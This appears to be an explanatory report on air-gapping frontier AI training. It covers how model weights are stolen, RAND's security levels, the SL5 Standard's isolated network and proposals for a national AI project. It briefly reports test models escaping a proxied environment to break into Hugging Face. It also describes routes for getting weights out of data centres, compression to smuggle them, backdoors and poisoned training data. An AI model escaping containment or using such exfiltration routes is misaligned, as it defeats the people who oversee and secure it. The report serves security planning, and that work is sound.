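# Air-gapping frontier AI training: what it protects, what it leaves open and whether it is worth the cost

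## Air gaps, model weights and how theft happens

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected computer system and outside networks. Data crosses it only by controlled physical transfer, such as on a drive that a guard inspects at the door, or through a device that passes data one way. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and some industrial operators have relied on air gaps for decades. Some researchers and officials now want the same protection for the computers that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, to stop foreign states from stealing them remotely. Another reason became prominent in 2026, when developers wanted to prevent models in training from accessing the internet.

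How much an air gap protects depends on where the valuable files are, and that follows from how developers make and run a model.

### From training run to running model

A large language model consists of an architecture, the fixed layout of its calculations, and weights, the numbers used in those calculations. The weights start out random. In pre-training, thousands of chips process an enormous body of text for weeks or months. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software. A scoring program or another model grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the well-graded behavior more likely.

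Hardware fails often in a training run of this size, so engineers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A long run produces many of them, and a thief who takes a late one has most of what the finished model would provide.

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. The weights no longer change at this stage, but every group of servers that answers requests needs a full copy in memory. A popular model therefore has copies in many data centers, all of which must accept customer traffic. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024 by the American research organization RAND, lists five settings where a developer has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, the developer's own internal use, the public service, and installations that other organizations run on their own premises. An air gap around the training cluster protects the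 weights only during training. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that some developers' researchers still kept weights on their laptops, though the speaker expected the practice to fade.

### Why thieves want the weights

Few organizations can afford the chips, data and skilled people needed to produce frontier model weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, puts the cost of developing leading closed models in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

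Using stolen weights costs very little by comparison. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief needs chips to run the model and needs to know its architecture, which an expert might be able to work out from the structure of the weights. The developer cannot monitor how the thief uses the model, enforce its restrictions or take the copy back.

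Other secrets matter too, but they are harder to protect. Many employees need to know a model's architecture to do their jobs, and an engineer can carry it out of the building in their head. Weights are too large for that. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), which comes to 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls weights "uniquely defensible assets" because people can't memorize them or pass them on in conversation, and moving them unnoticed is difficult.

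### The steps of a theft

A remote theft usually has four steps. The attackers get into a machine, perhaps with a stolen password or through a software flaw. They widen their access until they can read a copy of the weights. They copy the files. Then they move the copy out, which is called exfiltration. RAND lists 38 methods, in nine categories, that attackers can use in these steps. Many don't involve networks, such as bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery or breaking into the building.

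IAPS describes three ways attackers inside a data center can get data out. They can use the main network, the separate management network through which operators control the servers, or a covert channel, which carries data through something not designed for it.

The size of the weights sets a minimum time for the last step:

time = size in bits / link speed

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a server, transfers that much in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, so a security team may learn of the theft only after it is over. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. That gives the team half a year to notice, and the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it.

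A patient intelligence service could still succeed over half a year, though. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Compression can also reduce the size in the formula, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how this makes weights easier to smuggle out of a data center. The formula applies only to data sent over a link, and a thief could instead carry out a two-terabyte portable drive in a pocket.

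An air gap reduces the link speed to zero. It also blocks remote access, which is arguably the larger benefit because attackers then cannot start the other steps from abroad.

### Four degrees of isolation

In public debate, "air-gapped" often refers to any system with restricted internet access, but such systems differ greatly in what they protect against.

**Filtered internet access** lets the machines reach only approved outside addresses or services, commonly through a proxy, which is a server that fetches things on behalf of the others. This stops careless traffic and much ordinary crime, but it leaves a live connection, so security depends on the filtering software having no exploitable flaw. In July 2026, after models that OpenAI was testing had got out and broken into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face, OpenAI described its test setup as a "highly isolated environment". ITPro's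 *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the same description allowed for a proxy through which the models could install software packages. The setup therefore had filtered access rather than an air gap.

**Blocking internet access for the workload** stops the training job from opening any outside connection. The machines remain on a company network so that administrators can log in from their desks, storage systems can copy files and monitoring tools can collect data. An intruder who takes over an administrator's laptop may therefore be able to reach the cluster and get data out. The risk depends largely on how many such paths the operator has left open, which outsiders can seldom determine.

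A data diode is a connection that can physically carry data in only one direction. A typical design has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a sensor at the other, with no return fiber, so no software fault can reverse it. A diode pointing inward helps prevent theft because training data and software updates can enter but nothing can leave by that route. A diode pointing outward lets logs leave and keeps commands from coming in, but someone who already controls a machine inside could try to send weights out with the logs. A hardware limit on the outbound rate reduces that danger but doesn't remove it.

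With **full physical separation**, no cable or radio link connects the system to anything outside, including the management network. People carry data in and results out on physical media, under inspection. Much of the cost of an air gap comes from putting every dataset, software fix and measurement through this procedure.

Strictly speaking, a facility is air-gapped only if it is completely separated physically from outside networks or if every link to the outside is one-way. When a company or official says a model trains in an air-gapped facility, it is useful to ask about the management network, administrators' access and how results get out.

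### Five classes of attacker

Filtered access may be enough against an amateur but nearly worthless against a major intelligence service. RAND therefore sorts attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that can withstand attackers of that class.

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Matching security level |
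|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | SL3: likely stops them |
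| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, one year, up to $10 million, with state support | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

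The wording for SL5 is deliberately weaker than for the other levels. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. That judgment is the main reason SL5 calls for completely isolated storage of weights outside production use.

RAND also asked its experts how likely each class is to succeed with each of the 38 methods, one of which is digital access to an air-gapped network. For that method, their rough averages were at most 20 percent for OC1 and OC2, 20 to 40 percent for OC3 and OC4, and 60 to 80 percent for OC5. They gave both OC4 and OC5 more than an 80 percent chance of finding and using a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. By these estimates, an air gap greatly hinders a strong intelligence service's ordinary work (OC4) but hinders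 its few top-priority operations (OC5) less.

The figures are uncertain. They assume a target that is otherwise an average technology company with SL1 protections, so a site with guards, vetted staff and inspected equipment should do better. They also count a method as successful if it helps the attackers, even if no weights are stolen. RAND reports that its experts disagreed widely about this category of attack and about what it takes to reach SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

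### Thefts and leaks on record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. These findings are compatible because neither of RAND's cases was a break-in. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online after Meta had given them to researchers on request. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of one of its models, which its chief executive blamed on an employee of a customer with early access. An air gap around training would not have prevented either leak, because both companies had already given the weights to outsiders.

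The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-funded state operations they know about never become public. IAPS notes that most AI companies also do not have to report incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the intruder had acted alone, with no link to a foreign government.

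The nearest thing to a confirmed case since then is the breach of Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and at first said it had detected no unauthorized access to customers' models or datasets. On October 24, intruders got into its development machines through an outside cloud provider. According to 林 (2026), reporting from Taiwan in *警惕AI資安風險*, the company disclosed in November that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights.

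The accounts differ on which intrusion exposed the weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, links the partly built models to the misuse of credentials at the start of October. The Russian business outlet Инк mentions only the later intrusion and lists weights among the compromised data. None of the three accounts describes the theft of a complete model or of a frontier developer's own weights. Fireworks mainly gives developers access to open models, whose original weights anyone can download, so the exposed weights were probably customers' adapted versions.

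## What security standards and national-project plans demand

Two groups have called for air-gapping frontier AI training. Security specialists have written standards that a company could follow in its own buildings. Other writers want the US government to pay for an isolated site, and some of them also want it to run the AI project there. Both groups say "air-gapped", but they mean different degrees of isolation, from a locked room for a few researchers to a private network that joins offices and data centers in different cities.

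### Isolation in RAND's benchmarks

RAND gave each of its five security levels a benchmark, a list of measures it considered the minimum for that level. Isolated networks first appear at SL3, but that level doesn't require them. SL3 has to protect against insiders, and an engineer with ordinary read access to the weights can copy them. A developer can prevent this in three ways. It can give engineers access only through functions its security team has vetted, let them run any code on a machine that can send out very little data, or have them work on an isolated network, where they can run any code and see unlimited output. Machines on that network have no outside connection, their USB ports and Bluetooth are off, and security staff keep storage devices from entering or leaving the room.

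At this level, isolation gives researchers more freedom. RAND considers it promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but expensive and hard to scale. RAND limits direct access on such a network to 50 people.

At SL4, the developer must keep weights in a physically separate setup, which can be anything from one server to a whole data center. The setup may have outside connections, but each one must run through simple, special-purpose hardware that cannot execute arbitrary code, and a hardware limit caps the total data going out. Technicians strip cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts from the machines and remove the USB ports or fill them with epoxy. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these conditions, though a custom arrangement with a cloud company might.

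At SL5, the developer may keep weights on a completely isolated network. RAND expects training to happen there, along with any research that needs direct access to the weights. Data should leave this network rarely, and only after several people have reviewed and approved it. It is encrypted and carried on small media that are easy to destroy, such as optical disks, each able to hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave the network each month.

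At that rate a two-terabyte model would take 40 months to leak, even if the thief used the whole allowance. But in its advice on output limits, RAND recommends assuming that the useful size of the weights is no more than a tenth of their stored size, because a compressed or partial copy may still perform well. On that assumption, the leak could take four months or less.

Weights used to serve customers cannot stay on such a network. RAND proposes protecting them with a new device modeled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a cryptographic key without revealing it. The AI version would hold the weights, answer requests and carry out fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), but would have no function for reading the weights out. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, so isolating training would not have been enough to give a model with paying customers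 SL5 protection.

The levels also differ in ways that affect how much security depends on network isolation. At higher levels, RAND requires more independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It also requires more complete use of "zero trust", a design in which every user, device and program must prove its identity and permissions for each request, even from inside the company's own network.

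| Level | Network isolation for weights | Independent layers | Zero-trust maturity | Comparable US government protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | One of three options for people who work directly with weights | 2 | Advanced | Rules for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information |
| SL4 | Separate setup with a few controlled links | 4 | Optimal, the highest grade | FedRAMP High, a demanding standard for federal cloud services |
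| SL5 | Complete, or devices that never release the weights | 8 | Optimal, carried over from SL4 | Top Secret information held in special compartments |

RAND's experts disagreed most sharply over the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some said that weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access. Others thought that limit unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also expected that a developer would need help from the national security community to implement all the SL5 measures.

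### The SL5 Standard's air gap

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's top security level into specific controls in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written for the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025 and brings together engineers from frontier AI companies, government security specialists and data center operators. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes it as one of its projects on the page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The March 2026 text, version 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and lists them as additions to the US government's general catalogue of security controls.

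Thiergart and colleagues see their main customer as a company close to fully automating AI research. They argue that while a developer earns its money by selling access to a model, isolating that model means losing those sales. Isolation costs much less once the model's main value lies in the research it does inside the company, because its most important users are already inside the isolated network. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be one or two years from building its successor on its own. If internal research doesn't come to outweigh sales, it will be much harder for a company to convince its investors that it should isolate its best model.

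The design has two nested zones. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, is for model development, training and the company's internal use of its models. It has no connection to any external network and no systems that the public can reach. The inner zone consists of Weight Enclaves, each in a single building. Every system that reads the weights directly must run in an enclave, including those for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal calculations.

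A researcher who wants to try a new training method would write the code on the outer network. After testing, an authorized person would sign it cryptographically, and computers in the enclave would run only signed code. Nobody could open an interactive session in the enclave to adjust code while watching the weights change, which is how much machine learning research now happens. Results would return through a link with a hardware limit on outgoing data. Experiments that an AI model designs and runs by itself would stay in confined environments on the outer network, away from the weights.

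This is stricter than the isolated room in RAND's SL3 benchmark, where engineers gave up their outside connection but could otherwise work as they pleased. Thiergart and colleagues remove both the connection and that freedom, because a state can recruit an insider or plant malicious code in advance, and either could do a great deal of harm in a room where any program can run.

Any room with a system that can reach protected information must follow a suitable subset of the construction rules for SCIFs, the rooms in which US agencies handle their most sensitive classified material. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must be shielded and kept shut. Further shielding blocks the equipment's radio emissions, from which an eavesdropper outside could reconstruct data. Equipment must be connected by cable, and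 people enter through a small vestibule with interlocking doors. Guards must respond within five minutes to an alarm in any room where protected material is kept outside approved containers.

The draft departs from government practice by having a company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit the building, so the developer in effect certifies its own work. The company also does its own vetting in place of government clearances. Thiergart and colleagues say private vetting may not be enough against the strongest states and that the government may have to get involved.

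The SL5 Network can use encrypted connections to join several data centers and remote offices, such as one in San Francisco. Before traffic leaves a building, it passes through at least two encryptors in a row, each from a different manufacturer, and the receiving building reverses the process. Anyone who taps the cable sees only encrypted data, and a flaw in one manufacturer's product leaves the other layer intact.

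By the strict definition, a network like this is not air-gapped, because data travels both ways over cables that cross land the developer doesn't control, where cryptography protects it. Thiergart and colleagues use the term because nothing on the network connects to the internet or to anyone else's systems. The difference matters most if the encryption fails, since an attacker could then reach the outer network without entering a building. Full physical separation would rule that out.

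The enclaves reduce that danger because no network link joins them directly and weights move between sites on encrypted drives under guard. An intruder on the cable would still have to get into an enclave and then past its limit on outgoing data. But Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether several encryptors in series can secure long-distance links against a top state. Government agencies and their contractors can buy stronger encryptors, certified by the National Security Agency (NSA), that ordinary companies cannot.

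**Data coming in.** An isolated network still needs fresh training data, code and documents, any of which could carry an attack. Under the draft, all of it first goes to a physically separate staging area, where software looks for poisoned training data and text written to manipulate a model, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so the air gap does little against an attack hidden in approved data.

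The draft also lets developers decide which of their models need protection. Its rules apply to "covered models", those that pass capability thresholds the developer has chosen. A developer that set the thresholds high could comply fully with the standard and still train its best model on an ordinary connected cluster.

### What the companies have promised

Frontier developers publish voluntary safety frameworks that call for stronger security as models' capabilities become more dangerous. In 2024 RAND noted that these frameworks did not yet include concrete plans for the security measures, though the measures were a key part of the companies' commitments. RAND proposed its security levels partly to fill that gap.

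Little had improved a year later, according to *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo's 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection, which does not account for insiders or crime syndicates, for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Nevo found no commitment to any concrete security measure or benchmark in OpenAI's framework, which covered models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo also led the RAND study, so he was judging the companies by a scale he had helped design. But readers can easily check his claims against the frameworks, and the gap between SL2 and SL5 is too wide to be a matter of interpretation.

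Nevo gives two reasons why companies underinvest in security. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a widely used model to exploit in a future war, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime, so it has little reason to pay to prevent this. And a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't will fall behind them. Both reasons apply especially to isolation, which slows research every day and mostly benefits the rest of the country.

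Security staff from the companies have still taken part in the Task Force. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, among others, but add that this implies no endorsement of the whole document. Contributing to a draft doesn't commit a company to anything, and the Task Force isn't asking for adoption, only aiming for developers to be able to switch to SL5 within months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology said that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, on the present path, companies would probably automate AI research before reaching it, which is the situation the standard is supposed to protect against.

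### Plans for a national project

A company can build a SCIF-like data center, but it cannot collect foreign intelligence or order background checks with the force of law. This is one reason some writers want the government to play a larger role. Their plans differ on whether the state would own the secure building or take over AI development.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience with his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people. He wrote that "No startup can handle superintelligence" and expected the final stage to take place in a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified information.

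He argues for isolation mainly as a way to keep the United States ahead of China. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the essay's chapter on security, he describes a healthy lead as a buffer that would give the country time to make AGI safe. Theft would immediately remove that buffer. A summary of the chapter, posted on the note-taking site Coconote, lists his remedies as air-gapped data centers with military-level security, better hardware encryption, extensive staff vetting and attack exercises by agencies such as the NSA.

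Aschenbrenner also warns readers not to underrate foreign intelligence services, noting among other examples that a state has already infiltrated an air-gapped atomic weapons program. An air gap can therefore fail against a state, which may be why his list includes much more than air-gapping.

Later in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. The comparison implies scale, urgency and government direction, but not a particular network design. A program could match the Manhattan Project's budget without copying its closed, guarded sites.

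For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the American consultancy Gladstone AI spent 12 months studying how the country could set up and secure such a project and how it might fail. Gladstone interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, former state hackers, constitutional lawyers, researchers and executives at leading AI companies, and people who design and build data centers. The lawyers' expertise matters because a secret program of this importance would also raise questions about legal authority. Gladstone treats security as a condition for a national project, whereas a political call for a crash program can leave it for later.

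Nevo's plan for the Institute for Progress is the most specific about buildings, and it does not call for a government AGI program. He proposes that federal agencies first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible and whether existing sites would be suitable. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would then build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train large ones. These sites could host sensitive government work and, in an emergency, house a model found after training to be too dangerous to leave in an ordinary data center. Full-scale SL5 facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with private organizations, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

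In these facilities, Nevo wants most work on sensitive material to go through vetted interfaces that limit how much data they can send. Air-gapped access would be for people who need to use the material most flexibly, as in RAND's SL3 benchmark. He also wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems in live exercises every quarter, using unknown software flaws and physical break-ins, because commercial testers cannot imitate a top intelligence service.

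Nevo says that if national security came to depend on protecting an AI system from a hostile state, the United States would still be years away from being able to do it. He therefore proposes "optionality", which means developing the tools and sites now and deciding later whether to use them. Developers could meanwhile keep working as they do today. This makes his plan easier to accept than Aschenbrenner's, but it puts off the hardest decision, which is who would order a company to move its best model into the isolated site, and when.

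### Objections to a national project

A government program meant to win the AI race could also speed it up. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that a national project could bring a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations forward to the end of 2027. Epoch's earlier work had discussed a run of that size as a possibility for the end of the decade. As a share of the US economy, the project's yearly cost would be below that of NASA during the Apollo program. Pooling the computers that companies already have would bring progress forward by about a year even without much other help.

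*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that by presenting AI as a matter of national survival, *Situational Awareness* encourages governments to act in ways that create the dangerous rivalry it describes. The essay relies on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why states failed to remove plausible threats to human existence in the 20th century. In his account, states repeatedly put defending the nation ahead of protecting humanity as a whole, and this priority favored military force and deterrence over cooperation.

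Aschenbrenner replies that a secure lead makes caution possible. A country whose models can be stolen gains nothing by slowing down to test them, because its rival can take the weights and keep going. This is a good argument for security, but it supports a national project only if the government would use its lead for safety. Epoch's estimate suggests how tempting it would be to use that lead to go faster instead. Aschenbrenner also leaves out the risk that a rival that cannot see into an isolated site may assume the worst and hurry.

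This objection is much weaker if the plan is only to isolate training. Several companies could follow the SL5 Standard without pooling their computers, and compete just as they do now. Isolating a data center doesn't by itself make anyone train a bigger model, and it could slow training down, since the isolation rules make some ways of working impossible.

A single national project would put the most capable AI system in the country under the control of a small group. The measures that keep spies out would also keep out journalists, most legislators, independent researchers and competing companies. If those in charge used the system against political opponents or to escape legal limits on their power, few outsiders would be able to notice. Classification would make it harder for employees who did notice to tell anyone.

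Supporters of a national project can answer that power will be concentrated anyway, since only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and that voters have less influence over a chief executive than over a president. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that combining corporate and government power would be safer. Competing companies limit one another, and the government can regulate them from outside. A national project would remove both checks unless the law replaced them.

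Nevo's facilities would have a government owner and a private operator, so neither could easily act without the other knowing. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorize critical operations on protected weights. That rule works well against one corrupt employee but not when the people at the top agree with each other, which is the case that worries critics most. Protection against that would have to come from outside the site, for example from courts or from inspectors who answer to Congress, and both would need access that a strict security regime tends to refuse.

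The 2024 plans were urgent largely because of a forecast that AGI would arrive around 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, argued that this forecast rested on assumptions that needed far more scrutiny. If the forecast was wrong, the government could spend tens of billions of dollars on a site to guard against a danger that was still remote.

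Defenders of early action can make their case without the 2027 date. Secure buildings and specialized chips take years to plan and can't be added at short notice, so Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. What matters more to these defenders is when AI will do most of AI research, which the developers themselves have forecast for around the same time. A pilot site of the kind Nevo describes would also cost far less than a full project if the forecasts proved wrong, and could still protect government systems.

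### What federal policy has taken up

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. This is the cheapest of the advocates' requests and commits the government to the least. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft that cites the plan, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (NIST SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson 2026). It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers and lists the threats that are new or more serious in AI data centers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing AI, took part in the work.

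The draft describes a data center with many connections to the outside world. One of its four zones receives users' requests and passes them to a model. Other machines bring in data from external storage and may share datasets or models with outside parties. Guo and Tomlinson mention that operators of some high-security sites can limit how fast data passes through these gateways. They say operators sometimes need physical air-gapping to keep training data untainted and legally compliant. RAND and the SL5 Task Force, by contrast, want isolation chiefly to keep the weights from getting out.

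The draft notes that connecting data centers to train across several sites exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic. Thiergart and colleagues try to address the same weakness with paired encryptors. Guo and Tomlinson put more weight on monitoring and on zero trust, which they say prevents an attacker from stealing the model even after compromising one component.

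That claim is too strong if RAND's levels are roughly right. RAND already asks for the highest grade of zero trust at SL4 and still doesn't expect an SL4 system to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. The NIST draft itself gives a reason to doubt the claim. Servers contain a small separate processor that lets administrators control them remotely, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that such components run beneath the operating system and can bypass many traditional security controls. An attacker who controlled one might never need to make a request that a zero-trust system would check.

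The NIST draft is voluntary for private companies, and it does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for them approve. NIST took public comments on it until September 25, 2026. The draft covers only the computing environment. A separate initiative covers site perimeters, buildings, supply chains and staff, which take up a large part of the SL5 Standard.

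## Remote intrusion, and what spies do when it is cut off

Planners of isolated training sites assume that the most likely thief is a hacker working remotely from another country. An air gap is very effective against that thief, but much less so against a bribed engineer or a tampered server. An intelligence service that loses remote access still has officers who can arrange both. The value of a gap therefore depends partly on how easily the service can switch to these methods and what it must spend or risk to do so.

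### Which attacks a gap stops

The table sorts RAND's 38 methods of theft by whether an air gap would stop them at a training site with full physical separation. RAND didn't sort them this way, but most are easy to classify by whether they need a live connection to the machines that hold the weights. The table also gives the estimated chance of success for one method in each of RAND's nine categories. As before, success means one useful step toward the weights, not a complete theft.

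| Category (number of methods) | What the gap does | Example method | Crime syndicate or insider (OC3) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Ends remote use | Drawing on a large stock of zero-days | 20–40% | Over 80% |
| Abusing logins and passwords (4) | Ends remote use | Tricking staff | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Breaking the access control system (4) | Ends remote use | Exploiting a flaw in its code | 20–40% | 60–80% |
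| Going around the main defenses (3) | Protects copies inside the gap only | Finding a less secure copy | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Attacks specific to AI (5) | Blocks some, but not copying through the public service | Exploiting a flaw in machine-learning software | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Makes them harder | Wiretaps and eavesdropping | 20–40% | Over 80% |
| Physical access (7) | Leaves them open | Defeating locks, cameras and alarms | Up to 20% | Over 80% |
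| Supply chain (3) | Leaves them mostly open | Compromising equipment or services the company uses | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Human intelligence (5) | Leaves them open | Placing a trained candidate in a job | Up to 20% | Over 80% |

The 12 methods in the top three rows no longer work remotely, but an attacker with someone inside can still exploit a software flaw or use a stolen password.

An air gap doesn't remove the flaws in machine-learning software, but it prevents anyone outside from sending the machines the input that triggers them. RAND's experts estimated that an amateur had at most a 20 percent chance of finding and using such a flaw, compared with 60 to 80 percent for a leading state's ordinary operation and more than 80 percent for its top-priority operation. The software changes quickly and relies on many components that nobody has audited. Attackers have already exploited Ray, a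 program many leading AI companies use, to compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing time.

Isolation shuts out amateurs almost completely. RAND rated an amateur's chance of success above 20 percent for only ten of the 38 attack methods, and nine of those ten can be done remotely. The exception is leaving an infected USB device where an employee will find it.

For a top-priority operation by a strong state, RAND's estimate is above 80 percent for all five methods of human intelligence, which means influencing people instead of machines. For three methods, the estimate rises from at most 20 percent for a crime syndicate to more than 80 percent for such an operation. These are defeating the systems that control entry to a building, placing a trained candidate in a job, and gaining leverage over a company, for example by investing in it. None of the three requires a connection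 to the training machines, so an air gap leaves the strongest states with the methods in which they have the greatest advantage over criminals. However, RAND's experts disagreed widely about physical and human methods.

Distillation doesn't require access to the weights. A competitor sends a model many questions through its public service and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based companies were doing this on an industrial scale to leading American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July to operators it linked to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting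 its Claude models* (2026). Traffic peaked at almost three million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but the government warning describes the same practice. An air gap around training doesn't prevent distillation while the developer sells access to the model.

A gap can also fail without anyone noticing. Many US Secret and Top Secret networks run automated tests to check that they are cut off from the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened on such networks about 300 times a year. An attacker can also try to cause a lapse. In one scenario RAND describes, an intruder disrupts a critical service, expecting that engineers under pressure to restore it will connect a debugging device to a system that is supposed to stay isolated.

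### Why states prefer to work remotely

Remote intrusion is cheap for an intelligence agency that already has the tools. RAND puts the market price of a single zero-day between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and cites research in which the median zero-day stayed unknown to outsiders for five years after its discovery. A $2.5 million exploit used against 100 targets costs $25,000 per target. Each use raises the risk that someone will find and fix the flaw, but a careful agency can use one exploit for years. Simpler tools cost far less. RAND mentions a criminal service that sends fake login emails and can get around multifactor authentication, for a reported $400 a month.

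Remote intruders can work on a scale that human spies can't match. US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to documents RAND cites. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

Remote intrusion is also safe for the people who carry it out. A hacker who fails can try again the next day from an office at home, without the risk of prison that an officer takes by entering a foreign building. The victim may never learn who was responsible, and the government behind the attack can deny involvement.

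Three well-known breaches of technology companies show these advantages:

- **Operation Aurora.** Attackers used targeted deceptive messages to steal trade secrets from Google and other large American companies. Google disclosed the breach in January 2010 and said the attack had come from China.
- **SolarWinds.** In 2020 investigators found that intruders had hidden a backdoor in updates to widely used network management software. Those affected included Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and CISA itself. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.
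- **Storm-0558.** In 2023 a group that Microsoft described as based in China obtained a cryptographic key and used it to forge login tokens for Outlook, Microsoft's email service. RAND reports that this opened accounts at dozens of organizations.

In the SolarWinds and Storm-0558 cases, a single compromise gave the attackers access to many victims. A burglar or a recruited employee usually gives a spy service access to one organization at a time.

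An air gap would have stopped the intruders in all three cases from working from abroad. SolarWinds is the least clear-cut, because staff might have carried the infected update into an isolated network. Without an outside connection, though, the backdoor could not have received commands or sent files.

Leading AI companies still seem to be exposed to attacks of this kind. Two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, the level RAND designed to protect against crime syndicates and insiders, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek summary of Financial Times reporting. Anthropic acknowledged that it needs to invest more to counter advanced state threats. OpenAI said it has many layers of protection, some using AI. No published audit confirms the rating, but it fits the weak security commitments that Nevo found in the companies' frameworks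 in 2025.

### Is AI making the remote route cheaper?

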